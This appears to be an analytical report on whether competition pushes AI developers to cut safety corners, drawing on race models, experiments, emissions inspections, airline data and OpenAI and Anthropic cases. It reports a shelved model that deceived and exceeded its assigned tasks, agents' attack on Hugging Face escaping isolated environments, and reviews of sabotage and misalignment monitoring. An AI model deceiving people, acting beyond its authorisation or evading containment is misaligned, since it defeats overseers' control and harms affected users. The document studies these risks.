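Testing rules that apply to every developer can help with both the decaying rewards and the possible later prize. A developer that delays alone loses sales to its rivals, but if its rivals must pass the same tests, a week of testing costs it little more than the interest on its delayed revenue. In the earlier testing example, removing that competitive loss cut the remaining risk from 15 percent to 0.6 percent. A rule that only required spending on safety would be less effective, because the labs in Gan's model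 respond to such spending by speeding up.

Rules can also be too strict if the danger is small. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting developers choose whether to sign a binding safety pledge and penalizing only those who sign and then break it. In their race model, this makes developers more careful when they would all benefit from care, without punishing open risk-taking when they wouldn't. Like the original model, theirs ignores harm to outsiders. The pledge would be a poor safeguard against a shared catastrophe, because the most reckless developer could decline to sign.

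Another option is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. Leads would then vanish, and in Gan's model the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publications come late and leave things out, so part of the contest would remain. They also help foreign rivals.

Whether penalties deter corner-cutting depends on which reward they take away. Suppose that in the 2019 race model of Han and colleagues, an unsafe developer has a 50 percent chance in each round of being caught and losing that round's market benefit. If the final prize is a million rounds away, careful play spreads at any level of risk. If it is a hundred rounds away, careful play spreads only when the risk exceeds about 77 percent, because a prize that close outweighs a few rounds of lost sales.

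## What do experiments and other industries show?

Penalties, pledges and shared prizes work only if competitors respond to incentives roughly as the models assume. Researchers have tested parts of the models on volunteers and looked for corner-cutting in fields with better records than AI development, such as aviation.

### A race with safe and unsafe moves

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turns the race model of Han and colleagues into an online game. Two strangers each play a company developing a technology. In every round, both choose at the same time between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move also earns more points right away, for example 2.4 instead of 1 when the rival plays safe. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players share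 them.

Only players who win or tie face any danger. A winner who made only unsafe moves has a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. A winner who made unsafe moves half the time runs half that risk. The game lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on has a 20 percent chance of being the last.

Over nine rounds, the expected length of a game, two players who always move safely earn 59 points each. Two who always move unsafely can expect 61 points each in the 10 percent version, 27 in the 60 percent version and 7 in the 90 percent version. Yet the 338 players in the main analysis moved unsafely 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent version and 56 percent of the time in the other two.

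Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured before the race with a choice of gambles, also didn't predict who would move unsafely.

The difference between the 10 percent version and the other two is hard to interpret. Fernández Domingos and Han added that version after seeing the first results and recruited a different mix of people for it. More than two thirds were South African, compared with less than a quarter in the 60 percent version. The difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. So there is little evidence that greater danger made these players more careful, although they had only a few pounds at stake.

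The rival's last move was a better predictor. Players had about 1.8 times the odds of making an unsafe move after their rival made one, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. This resembles the matching strategies that can sustain restraint in continuing competition, but one unsafe move can also set off others. In the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.3, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance. The larger estimate may partly reflect pairs of two reckless players, although pairs that provoked each other early on would look much the same.

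### Does falling behind make people reckless?

Several of the theories predict that a player who is behind will take more risks. The title of Fernández Domingos and Han's paper suggests that their players did, but the evidence is weak. In their fullest analysis, when both players had just moved safely, being one more step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result is barely significant ($p=0.048$), and it is not significant when each player's first move is left out ($p=0.113$).

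The pattern also depends on what the player did last. If the player just made an unsafe move while the rival played safe, being a step ahead is instead associated with slightly higher estimated odds of another unsafe move. Averaged over all situations, position has no clear association with unsafe moves. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

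Unsafe moves also put players in the lead, which makes leaders and laggards hard to compare. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the same data, winners moved unsafely 16 percentage points more often than losers. A reckless player is therefore likely to be ahead even if being ahead makes people more careful.

The game protects players who fall behind from disaster, which an AI race might not do. Suppose a rival always moves unsafely in the 90 percent version. A player who does the same can expect 7 points. One who moves safely once and unsafely from then on stays half a step behind, never faces the danger, and earns about 17 points. The experiment cannot show what people would do if a disaster struck both players. They might hold back because they had more to lose, or race because falling behind no longer kept them safe.

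### Effort near the finish

Fernández Domingos and Han's game offers a single large prize, but it cannot test for a final sprint because players don't know when the game will end. From the fifth round on, every round is equally likely to be the last, so players have no reason to save their unsafe moves for a particular round.

Players who knew when the game would end would have a strong reason to move unsafely. Suppose two players in the 90 percent version know that the ninth round is the last, and both have moved safely for eight rounds. If the rival moves safely again, one unsafe move wins the whole prize, and the risk is just 10 percent because it is only one move in nine. That unsafe move is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for another safe move. If the rival also moves unsafely, an unsafe move is still worth 54 points and a safe one only 9. So theory predicts that both players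 would move unsafely in the last round, even in this most dangerous version of the game.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (2002), Zizzo's laboratory test of Harris and Vickers's model, comes closer to an answer, though it measured research spending and left out precautions. Tied players invested more when they were nearer the end. But players also tended to invest more the further they had progressed, for reasons the theory did not explain, and this could account for the increase among tied players. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a firm with no rivals would also speed up, so the result doesn't show that competition made tied players invest more.

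In Zizzo's experiment, followers were more persistent than the theory predicts. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the contest did not turn into a near-monopoly as the gap widened. In the models by Fudenberg and colleagues and by Liu, a sprint is unlikely partly because a follower with no hope of winning quits. If real followers carry on, close finishes may be more common than those models imply.

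A newer experiment found followers less persistent. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had pairs of players race to accumulate a target amount of knowledge. The race had no fixed number of rounds, and the players knew each other's position. Players put in the most effort when tied, less when leading and the least when behind. Those who started behind were less likely to win. Players also invested more just after gaining knowledge that spilled over from their rival.

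When players started level, they lost more of the potential gains from the race. This supports the idea that close competitors push each other into wasteful effort. Neither experiment shows whether players would have tested less to make that effort.

Breitmoser and colleagues ran an experiment in which players competed for a series of prizes with no known end. The players were much less sensitive to small changes in the set-up than the theory predicts. In most versions, one player eventually took a lasting lead, and players invested most when they were close together. Hörner's theory, however, allows competition to be fiercer when players are further apart.

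Breitmoser and colleagues conclude that a desire to beat each other was not the main reason players invested more when the race was close. A model in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes explains the players' choices reasonably well.

This result doesn't fit the hypothesis that continuing competition creates the same pressure in every product generation. If research draws people away from testing, corner-cutting would fade once one firm had a secure lead, unless something such as imitation kept helping its rivals catch up.

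### Language models in the same game

Companies may leave some of these decisions to AI agents. Pham and colleagues had seven language models play Fernández Domingos and Han's game against copies of themselves, and compared their first five rounds with those of 340 people. People chose the unsafe move 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

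People and Claude Opus 5 played differently in ways these averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 moved unsafely almost every time in the low-risk version and almost never in the high-risk one, while people hardly changed. Pham and colleagues also sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, and found that people used all eleven while Claude Opus 5 used only two. An industry that relied on one such model could therefore be much more uniformly careful or reckless than a group of people.

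The models' play also depended heavily on their instructions. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt about how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Changing that description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer's instructions could therefore matter more than its choice of model.

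Some of the models' games also show that comparing leaders with laggards can mislead. In races among three to five copies of GPT-5-nano, when the executive was not described, the model moved unsafely 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the executive was described as bold, the order reversed, with 63 percent unsafe moves when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suggest that a bold model makes so many unsafe moves that the copies in the lead are mostly those that have already been reckless.

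A model can also make a valid move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time, and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. They did not give this test to the seven models in the main comparison, which may understand the game better. Still, the results come from particular models and prompts, and they are poor evidence of how the companies that make those models would behave.

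### Scientists racing to publish

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied structural biologists in races that mattered to their careers. These scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. A team usually grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and builds a model that fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals give better data, and more time spent on the model gives a better fit, but each team decides when its result is good enough.

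The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, held nearly 150,000 structures by the end of the period Hill and Stein studied. The archive calculates or checks several measures of how precise each structure is and how well it fits the data, so scientists cannot exaggerate a structure's quality. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's importance by predicting its citations from facts available before the project started. Structures at the 90th percentile of importance were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished the more important structures over two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

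Hill and Stein checked whether quality falls with importance simply because important proteins are harder to work on. They looked at government-funded groups whose mission is to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20 percent of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent for other scientists. If difficulty were the explanation, quality should fall with importance just as much in these groups, but it fell less.

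Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project appeared. Scientists who thought a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This is direct evidence that competition makes professionals skip precautions, although the survey recorded what they said they would do, not what they did.

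Hill and Stein's model explains how a race can have this effect without a final sprint. A scientist who works on a project for a time $m$ expects a reward of

$$e^{-rm}\,P\,Q(m)\,[\pi\theta_1+(1-\pi)\theta_2],$$

where $P$ is the project's importance, $Q(m)$ is its quality, $\pi$ is the chance of finishing first, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the shares of credit for coming first and second. More time raises $Q$ but lowers $\pi$. Since scientists cannot see how far their rivals have got, they choose from the start to spend less time, and no moment is more tempting than another.

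As with the testing hurdle, a larger reward does not by itself change how long a scientist works. Scientists spend less time on important problems only because those problems attract more rivals, which makes it riskier to take longer.

The prize gap in races for scientific priority is fairly small. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race received 21 percent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal. If citations were the whole reward, the prize gap would be about 0.21. Two teams in the precipice model would both take full precautions at that gap if $\mu=1$ and they had no information about capabilities.

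The scientists may cut corners anyway because the last weeks of work add so little. Suppose the gap between a structure's quality and perfection halves every thirteen weeks, and the interest rate is 10 percent. A scientist with no rival works for 63 weeks. Now suppose there is an even chance of a rival, who could have started at any time from a year earlier to a year later, and whoever finishes second loses 21 percent of the credit. In equilibrium, both scientists stop after 55 weeks, but the eight lost weeks lower quality only from 96.5 to 94.7 percent of perfection. In the precipice model, by contrast, the first cut in safety does as much damage as any later cut.

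Later teams of structural biologists repaired most of the damage by producing better versions of the poor structures. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeat experiments, at $120,000 each, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. A developer can also correct an unreliable product in its next version, but it couldn't undo a catastrophe that way.

### Customers who want a lenient inspector

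A reputation for quality protects people only if customers want the precautions. Drivers generally want their cars to pass an emissions test, even if the cars pollute too much. New York State leaves these tests to private garages, and a garage that passes a car that should fail may win years of repair work from the grateful owner.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at 11,423 of the state's garages. Garages with more rivals nearby had higher pass rates. Each extra rival, up to the sixth, raised the pass rate by less than the one before. Garages with more rivals were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

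Cleaner cars are unlikely to explain this pattern, because Bennett and colleagues found that competition raised leniency significantly more for the cars whose results mechanics could manipulate most easily. For cars built before 1996, a mechanic measures the exhaust and can cheat by making a temporary adjustment or testing a different car. Newer cars have a computer that monitors the engine and stores any faults. Bennett and colleagues also cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that between 20 and 50 percent of cars that should fail pass by fraud.

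This is some of the best evidence that continuing competition produces steady corner-cutting. Competition between garages has no end point, and each test is a routine transaction. The prospect of future business encourages care in the bank charter example, but garages gain future business by breaking the rules. New garages, which had few customers and poor odds of survival, became more lenient in response to competition than established ones did.

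Stricter standards do not necessarily help. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when the state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. They also found a sudden drop in the number of results just at the legal limit, as one would expect if inspectors were helping cars slightly over the limit to pass.

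Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Volkswagen installed devices that could detect when a car was being tested and change how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that used more reliable measurements than laboratory tests provide. The study found more cheating where competition was fiercer, as judged by a carmaker's market share and the number of similar models on sale.

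The garages are more like outside AI auditors than AI developers. If a developer can choose its auditor, as a driver can choose a garage, auditors competing for its business have a reason to be lenient. This would weaken the White House accord, which relies on outside auditors, unless somebody else chose the auditors or checked their work. Garages whose customers were less likely to leave were also less likely to become lenient when competition increased, which suggests making it harder for developers to switch auditors.

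The comparison with developers themselves is weaker, because many of their customers want a system that is safe for its users. The comparison fits best when a precaution makes the product less useful to the buyer and mainly protects other people.

### Airlines under financial pressure

Airline passengers want safety, and a crash can be disastrous for the airline. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents the following year, particularly if they were small or medium-sized. The costs of those accidents could not have caused the low profits, which came first.

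Lower profits might lead to accidents because an airline can't afford new equipment or because its owners have less to lose. A bank with a less valuable charter also has less to lose, which gives it a reason to gamble. If competition reduced AI developers' profits, either mechanism could make them less careful. But Rose compared airlines by profit, not by number of rivals, and she says her findings do not settle whether deregulating air travel was a good idea.

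A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a more complicated pattern. BYU News, in *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, reports that airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's goal, and the chance of an accident was 7 percent lower for every 10 percent by which profits missed or exceeded that goal.

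One possible reason is that an airline just short of its target can reach it by making small savings, including on safety, while one far short of it cannot. Madsen, who conducted the study, doubts that managers make this trade consciously. His finding partly conflicts with Rose's, since a collapse in profits should make an airline more dangerous according to her results and safer according to his. If the explanation is right, a target can cause a burst of corner-cutting even when no rival is about to win anything. An AI company that had promised investors a certain level of sales might face similar pressure before a release.

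Both studies rely on accidents, which are rare. The airlines Rose studied had about three accidents per million departures in the early 1980s. An airline with 100,000 departures a year could expect three in ten years, and one twice as dangerous could expect six. But the more dangerous airline would still have a 15 percent chance of three or fewer. Earlier researchers, who had less data than Rose, found little connection between finances and accidents.

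Disasters caused by AI would be harder still to learn from, because developers release far fewer systems than airlines operate flights. Suppose one developer runs a 1 percent risk of disaster with each release and another runs a 2 percent risk. If each releases four systems a year, the careful developer has a 67 percent chance of avoiding disaster for ten years, compared with 45 percent for the careless one. Customers and regulators could learn very little from a clean record about which developer was more careful.

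Minor incidents are more common than accidents and might give an earlier warning. Rose counted 87 per million departures, about thirty times the accident rate. But she warns that what counts as an incident is partly a judgement, and that a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one. If AI developers report their own incidents, the company that reports the most may not be the least careful.

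## Do AI developers cut corners steadily, in bursts or not at all?

AI disasters are too rare to show which developers are careful, but some of their decisions about precautions are public. Developers publish safety reports, announce delays and rewrite their own rules, and their employees sometimes talk to newspapers.

These decisions should differ depending on how competition affects developers. Suppose a developer with no rivals would test each system for twelve weeks.

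| Account | Weeks of testing in five successive releases | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Steady corner-cutting | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | Safety documents are late or thin by a similar amount each time |
| Bursts | 12, 12, 3, 12, 2 | Tests shrink and rules weaken near a rival's launch or a major new capability |
| No corner-cutting | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | The developer accepts delays that cost it customers or its lead |

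Bursts of corner-cutting around rival launches would be hard to recognise. Zhang and colleagues found that a flagship model faces a new rival of similar or greater ability more than once every two weeks. If launches come at random at that rate, at least 63 percent of releases will fall within a week of a rival's launch. Most short tests would therefore look like responses to a rival, even if none were. Bursts should be easier to detect around major capability thresholds, which are rarer.

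### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers to examine new models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had also become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. Some researchers inside the company said it no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

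This is the most direct evidence that a leading developer reduced its precautions. A lasting fall in testing time from months to days would fit steady corner-cutting better than a sprint before one important launch. But testing took "sometimes less than a week", so other models may have been tested for much longer, and the reports don't list testing times for each model.

OpenAI gave its own explanation four days later in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced a new version of its policy for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. It had built automated tests for this purpose and would still have experts do slower "deep dives".

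A shorter test needn't be a worse one if a computer can find in a day the faults that people used to find in a month. But automated tests are limited to what somebody thought of measuring. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes them as proxies for the dangerous capability, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can ask for a deep dive if it needs more evidence. Less testing time would therefore matter most for dangers that nobody has written a test for yet.

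More frequent releases also make testing times harder to compare. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes how much of a risky activity a company does from how careful it is each time, as with the miles somebody drives and the care they take per mile. A developer that once tested one system a year for 26 weeks, and now tests twelve versions a year for a week each, has cut its testing per version by 96 percent but its testing per year by only 54 percent. The yearly figure may be the fairer one if each new version differs little from the last, but the per-version figure is fairer if any version could contain a new danger.

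Safety documents were also late or missing that spring. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its model card, a document that describes a model and its tests, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in mid-April without a separate safety report, saying GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It covers a minor update only if the update is unexpectedly capable, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. A company can therefore keep its promise even if it publishes nothing about a particular model. A late document is also weaker evidence of cutting corners than a short test, because the developer may have finished testing on time and been slow to write up the results.

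### Permission to match a careless rival

The April 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements for a type of dangerous capability if another developer releases a system with that type of capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the rival has done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

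The argument for the clause is strongest when the danger comes from malicious users. If they can already get the same help from a rival's model, strict safeguards at OpenAI send them elsewhere and prevent little harm. The argument is weaker when a system itself might do something harmful, because each careless developer then adds a new source of risk. Suppose a rival's system has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and OpenAI relaxes its safeguards, raising its own system's chance from 1 to 4 percent. The chance of at least one disaster rises from about 6 to 9 percent, even though OpenAI is still more careful than the rival. This change would violate the condition about overall risk but meet the condition about staying ahead of the rival on safety.

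Staying more careful than the least careful developer is a weak limit on cutting corners. If two companies test for ten weeks and a third for two, the first two could both drop to three weeks and still test longer than the third.

The clause describes a developer that responds to its rivals, like the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment who chose unsafe moves more often after their rival did. Any corner-cutting under the clause would come in steps, each after a rival cut corners. OpenAI would have to announce a formal adjustment, so outsiders should be able to tell if it makes one. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's carelessness could influence that decision without any announcement.

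### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance that its systems were safe. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an exchange about this decision between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin listed the decision with eight other actions he thought were hard to reconcile with the company's warnings, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending to speed up AI research, and a second safety framework with no binding rules for systems that Anthropic uses only internally.

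Amodei called the spending ordinary business and defended both policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He argued more broadly that Anthropic is trying to start a "race to the top" by proving that careful development is possible and so raising the standard for everyone. He said this works far better when the company is at the frontier.

A company that believes this has a safety reason to stay ahead, and that reason could also justify skipping precautions. In the precipice model, the belief raises the prize gap, because losing to a less careful rival is worse than losing to an equally careful one. Suppose two firms with publicly known capabilities and $\mu=1$ each valued a rival's success at half of their own, then lowered that to 30 percent because they distrusted each other's safety work. The prize gap would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and the chance of disaster from 42 to 54 percent. Amodei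 would presumably reply that the model leaves out imitation. If a careful leader makes its rivals more careful too, its lead could reduce the total risk.

Amodei also listed actions that Anthropic had taken for safety at a commercial cost. It supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, when that was politically risky, put strong safeguards against biological misuse on its models, and delayed the release of its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that such actions were costly but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

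Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause makes a burst of corner-cutting easier, but it doesn't show that the company has skipped a test or otherwise cut corners. If Anthropic would never have needed to pause, the change made no difference to its precautions. The promise would have mattered most when the company had a powerful system and couldn't show that it was safe, which is also when a single-prize race would put it under the most pressure to continue.

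Seven months later, Amodei proposed that companies slow down together. The two choices are consistent in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm's willingness to slow down can depend on what it expects its rivals to do.

### OpenAI slows down at a threshold

OpenAI's framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to revise the framework before it had any.

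In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named two developments that had made the growing risks clear: its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. According to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), the company paused frontier training and moved resources into safety. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its safety rules.

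On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A developer sprinting for a single prize would be expected to hurry at this point, but OpenAI stopped part of its training. A company can slow work on its next system and still hurry to sell its current ones, though. OpenAI kept releasing products, launching GPT-6 Astra in September and two more GPT-6 models later that month, a pace that Gangwar (2026) calls "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

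On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for instructions. Beaumont (2026) explains in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour.

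These faults would also have bothered customers, who don't want an assistant that lies to them or does things they never asked for, so the decision may have been partly quality control. Trout argues that markets give companies some reason to prevent accidents that hurt their customers, but much less reason to prevent catastrophes that mostly hurt other people. A better test of restraint would be a delay over a danger that buyers would never notice.

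The delay also cost OpenAI fairly little. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old, so OpenAI gave up only the extra revenue a better model would have earned, as in the replacement effect. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, perhaps a month after the planned launch of GPT-6.1. At the rate of decay Zhang and colleagues measured, a month's delay costs a version about a fifth of its potential share of revenue.

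Shelving one model is only modest evidence of thorough testing. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, and that full testing catches 90 percent of such faults while hurried testing catches 50 percent. A developer that tests fully then shelves 18 percent of its models, and one that hurries shelves 10 percent. If we start out thinking a developer is equally likely to be either kind, seeing it shelve one model should raise our estimate of the chance that it tests fully from 50 to 64 percent.

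Outside pressure may also have contributed. Beaumont notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, as technology companies faced new demands for accountability. OpenAI had already seen from the attack on Hugging Face how a failure could damage its reputation, so it may have been cautious to protect valuable future business.

Still, OpenAI kept tightening its rules that autumn. On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described a full safety case, the kind of detailed argument used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens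 model safeguards after security incident* reports that by then the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, because the July incident had shown that isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models on their own.

Care after an accident does not show that there was enough care before it. OpenAI may have relied on isolation because it was in a hurry, or because it had good reason to think isolation would work. The safeguards it added later fit both explanations.

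According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI has an interest in saying so because it is asking those rivals to accept common limits. But if the loss was real, this case comes closer than the others to a developer giving up part of its position for safety.

### What outside evaluators found at Anthropic

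Anthropic publishes reports that argue its models carry little risk of catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's summer 2025 models would act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe.

In February 2026, another report, from Anthropic, argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed in May but judged the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It was persuaded by evidence that emerged after the model concerned, Claude Opus 4.6, was released. This included METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field.

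Some of the faults that METR found would have been easy to avoid. Anthropic surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". These faults look more like the result of haste or inattention than of limits in measurement science, since a larger survey needs no new methods.

The August 2026 report found a low risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR assessed the report in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate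 for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

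In its November review of the part about automated research, METR accepted that the risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. When a company changes a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders have trouble telling whether the new definition is better or just more convenient for the company.

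In all three reviews, METR found the conclusion believable but the evidence for it weaker than it needed to be. This is the closest thing here to a consistent shortfall, though it is in the quality of the evidence rather than the weeks spent testing. Some of it may not be corner-cutting, because perhaps nobody yet knows how to rule out misalignment with confidence. But if the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, the same shortfall will become more dangerous as the models improve.

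The reviews are also slow compared with how fast products change. The August report covers models up to July 15, and METR published its first review of the report fourteen weeks after that cutoff. A typical frontier model version loses about half of its share of revenue in that time.

### Why a short test is hard to interpret

METR also tests some Anthropic models before their release. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. METR would have needed harder tasks to do that, so a longer test with the same tasks might have found little more.

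For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Those ten days and the six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4 don't form a trend, because the first figure is an outside group's access to examine a particular kind of ability and the second is a different company's whole period of testing.

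A constant amount of testing can also hide a growing shortfall as systems become more capable. If a system in 2025 needed twelve weeks of testing and its successor needs sixteen, a developer that always tests for twelve weeks looks consistent but is now four weeks short. If better tools then cut the necessary time to eight weeks, twelve weeks would be more than enough.

Rules also change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer that produces more safety documents after such rules arrive may only be complying with them. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of dangerous capabilities in April 2025, Fortune described a change from mandatory tests to voluntary ones. OpenAI said it did this because persuasion did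 not meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society, but someone counting tests would record a cut whatever the reason.

Developers also choose much of what the public learns. A company has more reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety than that it shortened a test. Leaks may be biased in the other direction, because worried employees are more likely to call a newspaper than satisfied ones. Developers can also influence what outside evaluators publish. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for Mythos 5.1 before METR approved the final text, and it redacted much of the evidence behind METR's study of Anthropic's research speed.

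The hardest problem is that nobody can observe how much OpenAI or Anthropic would test if they had no rivals. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, lists several reasons besides competition why developers might take too little care: they could not pay for the damage from a large enough disaster, their founders tend to be overconfident, and a government might rescue them. Any of these could also lead a monopolist to test too little.

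Researchers could partly avoid this problem by recording how long a developer plans to test a system and then checking whether a rival's surprise launch shortens the test. The developer's general attitude to safety would be the same before and after the launch, so a shorter test would be good evidence of competitive pressure. The OpenRouter data give launch dates for hundreds of model versions, but the study would also need planned and actual testing times and a record of what each test covered.

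Such a study would also take years. Suppose testing times usually vary by about two weeks between releases, and a surprise launch shortens them by one week on average. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 64 releases affected by a surprise launch and 64 that were not. Five developers with four major releases a year each would take more than six years to produce all 128. A sprint that cut ten weeks from a single test would be obvious much sooner, as long as someone outside the company knew the original schedule.
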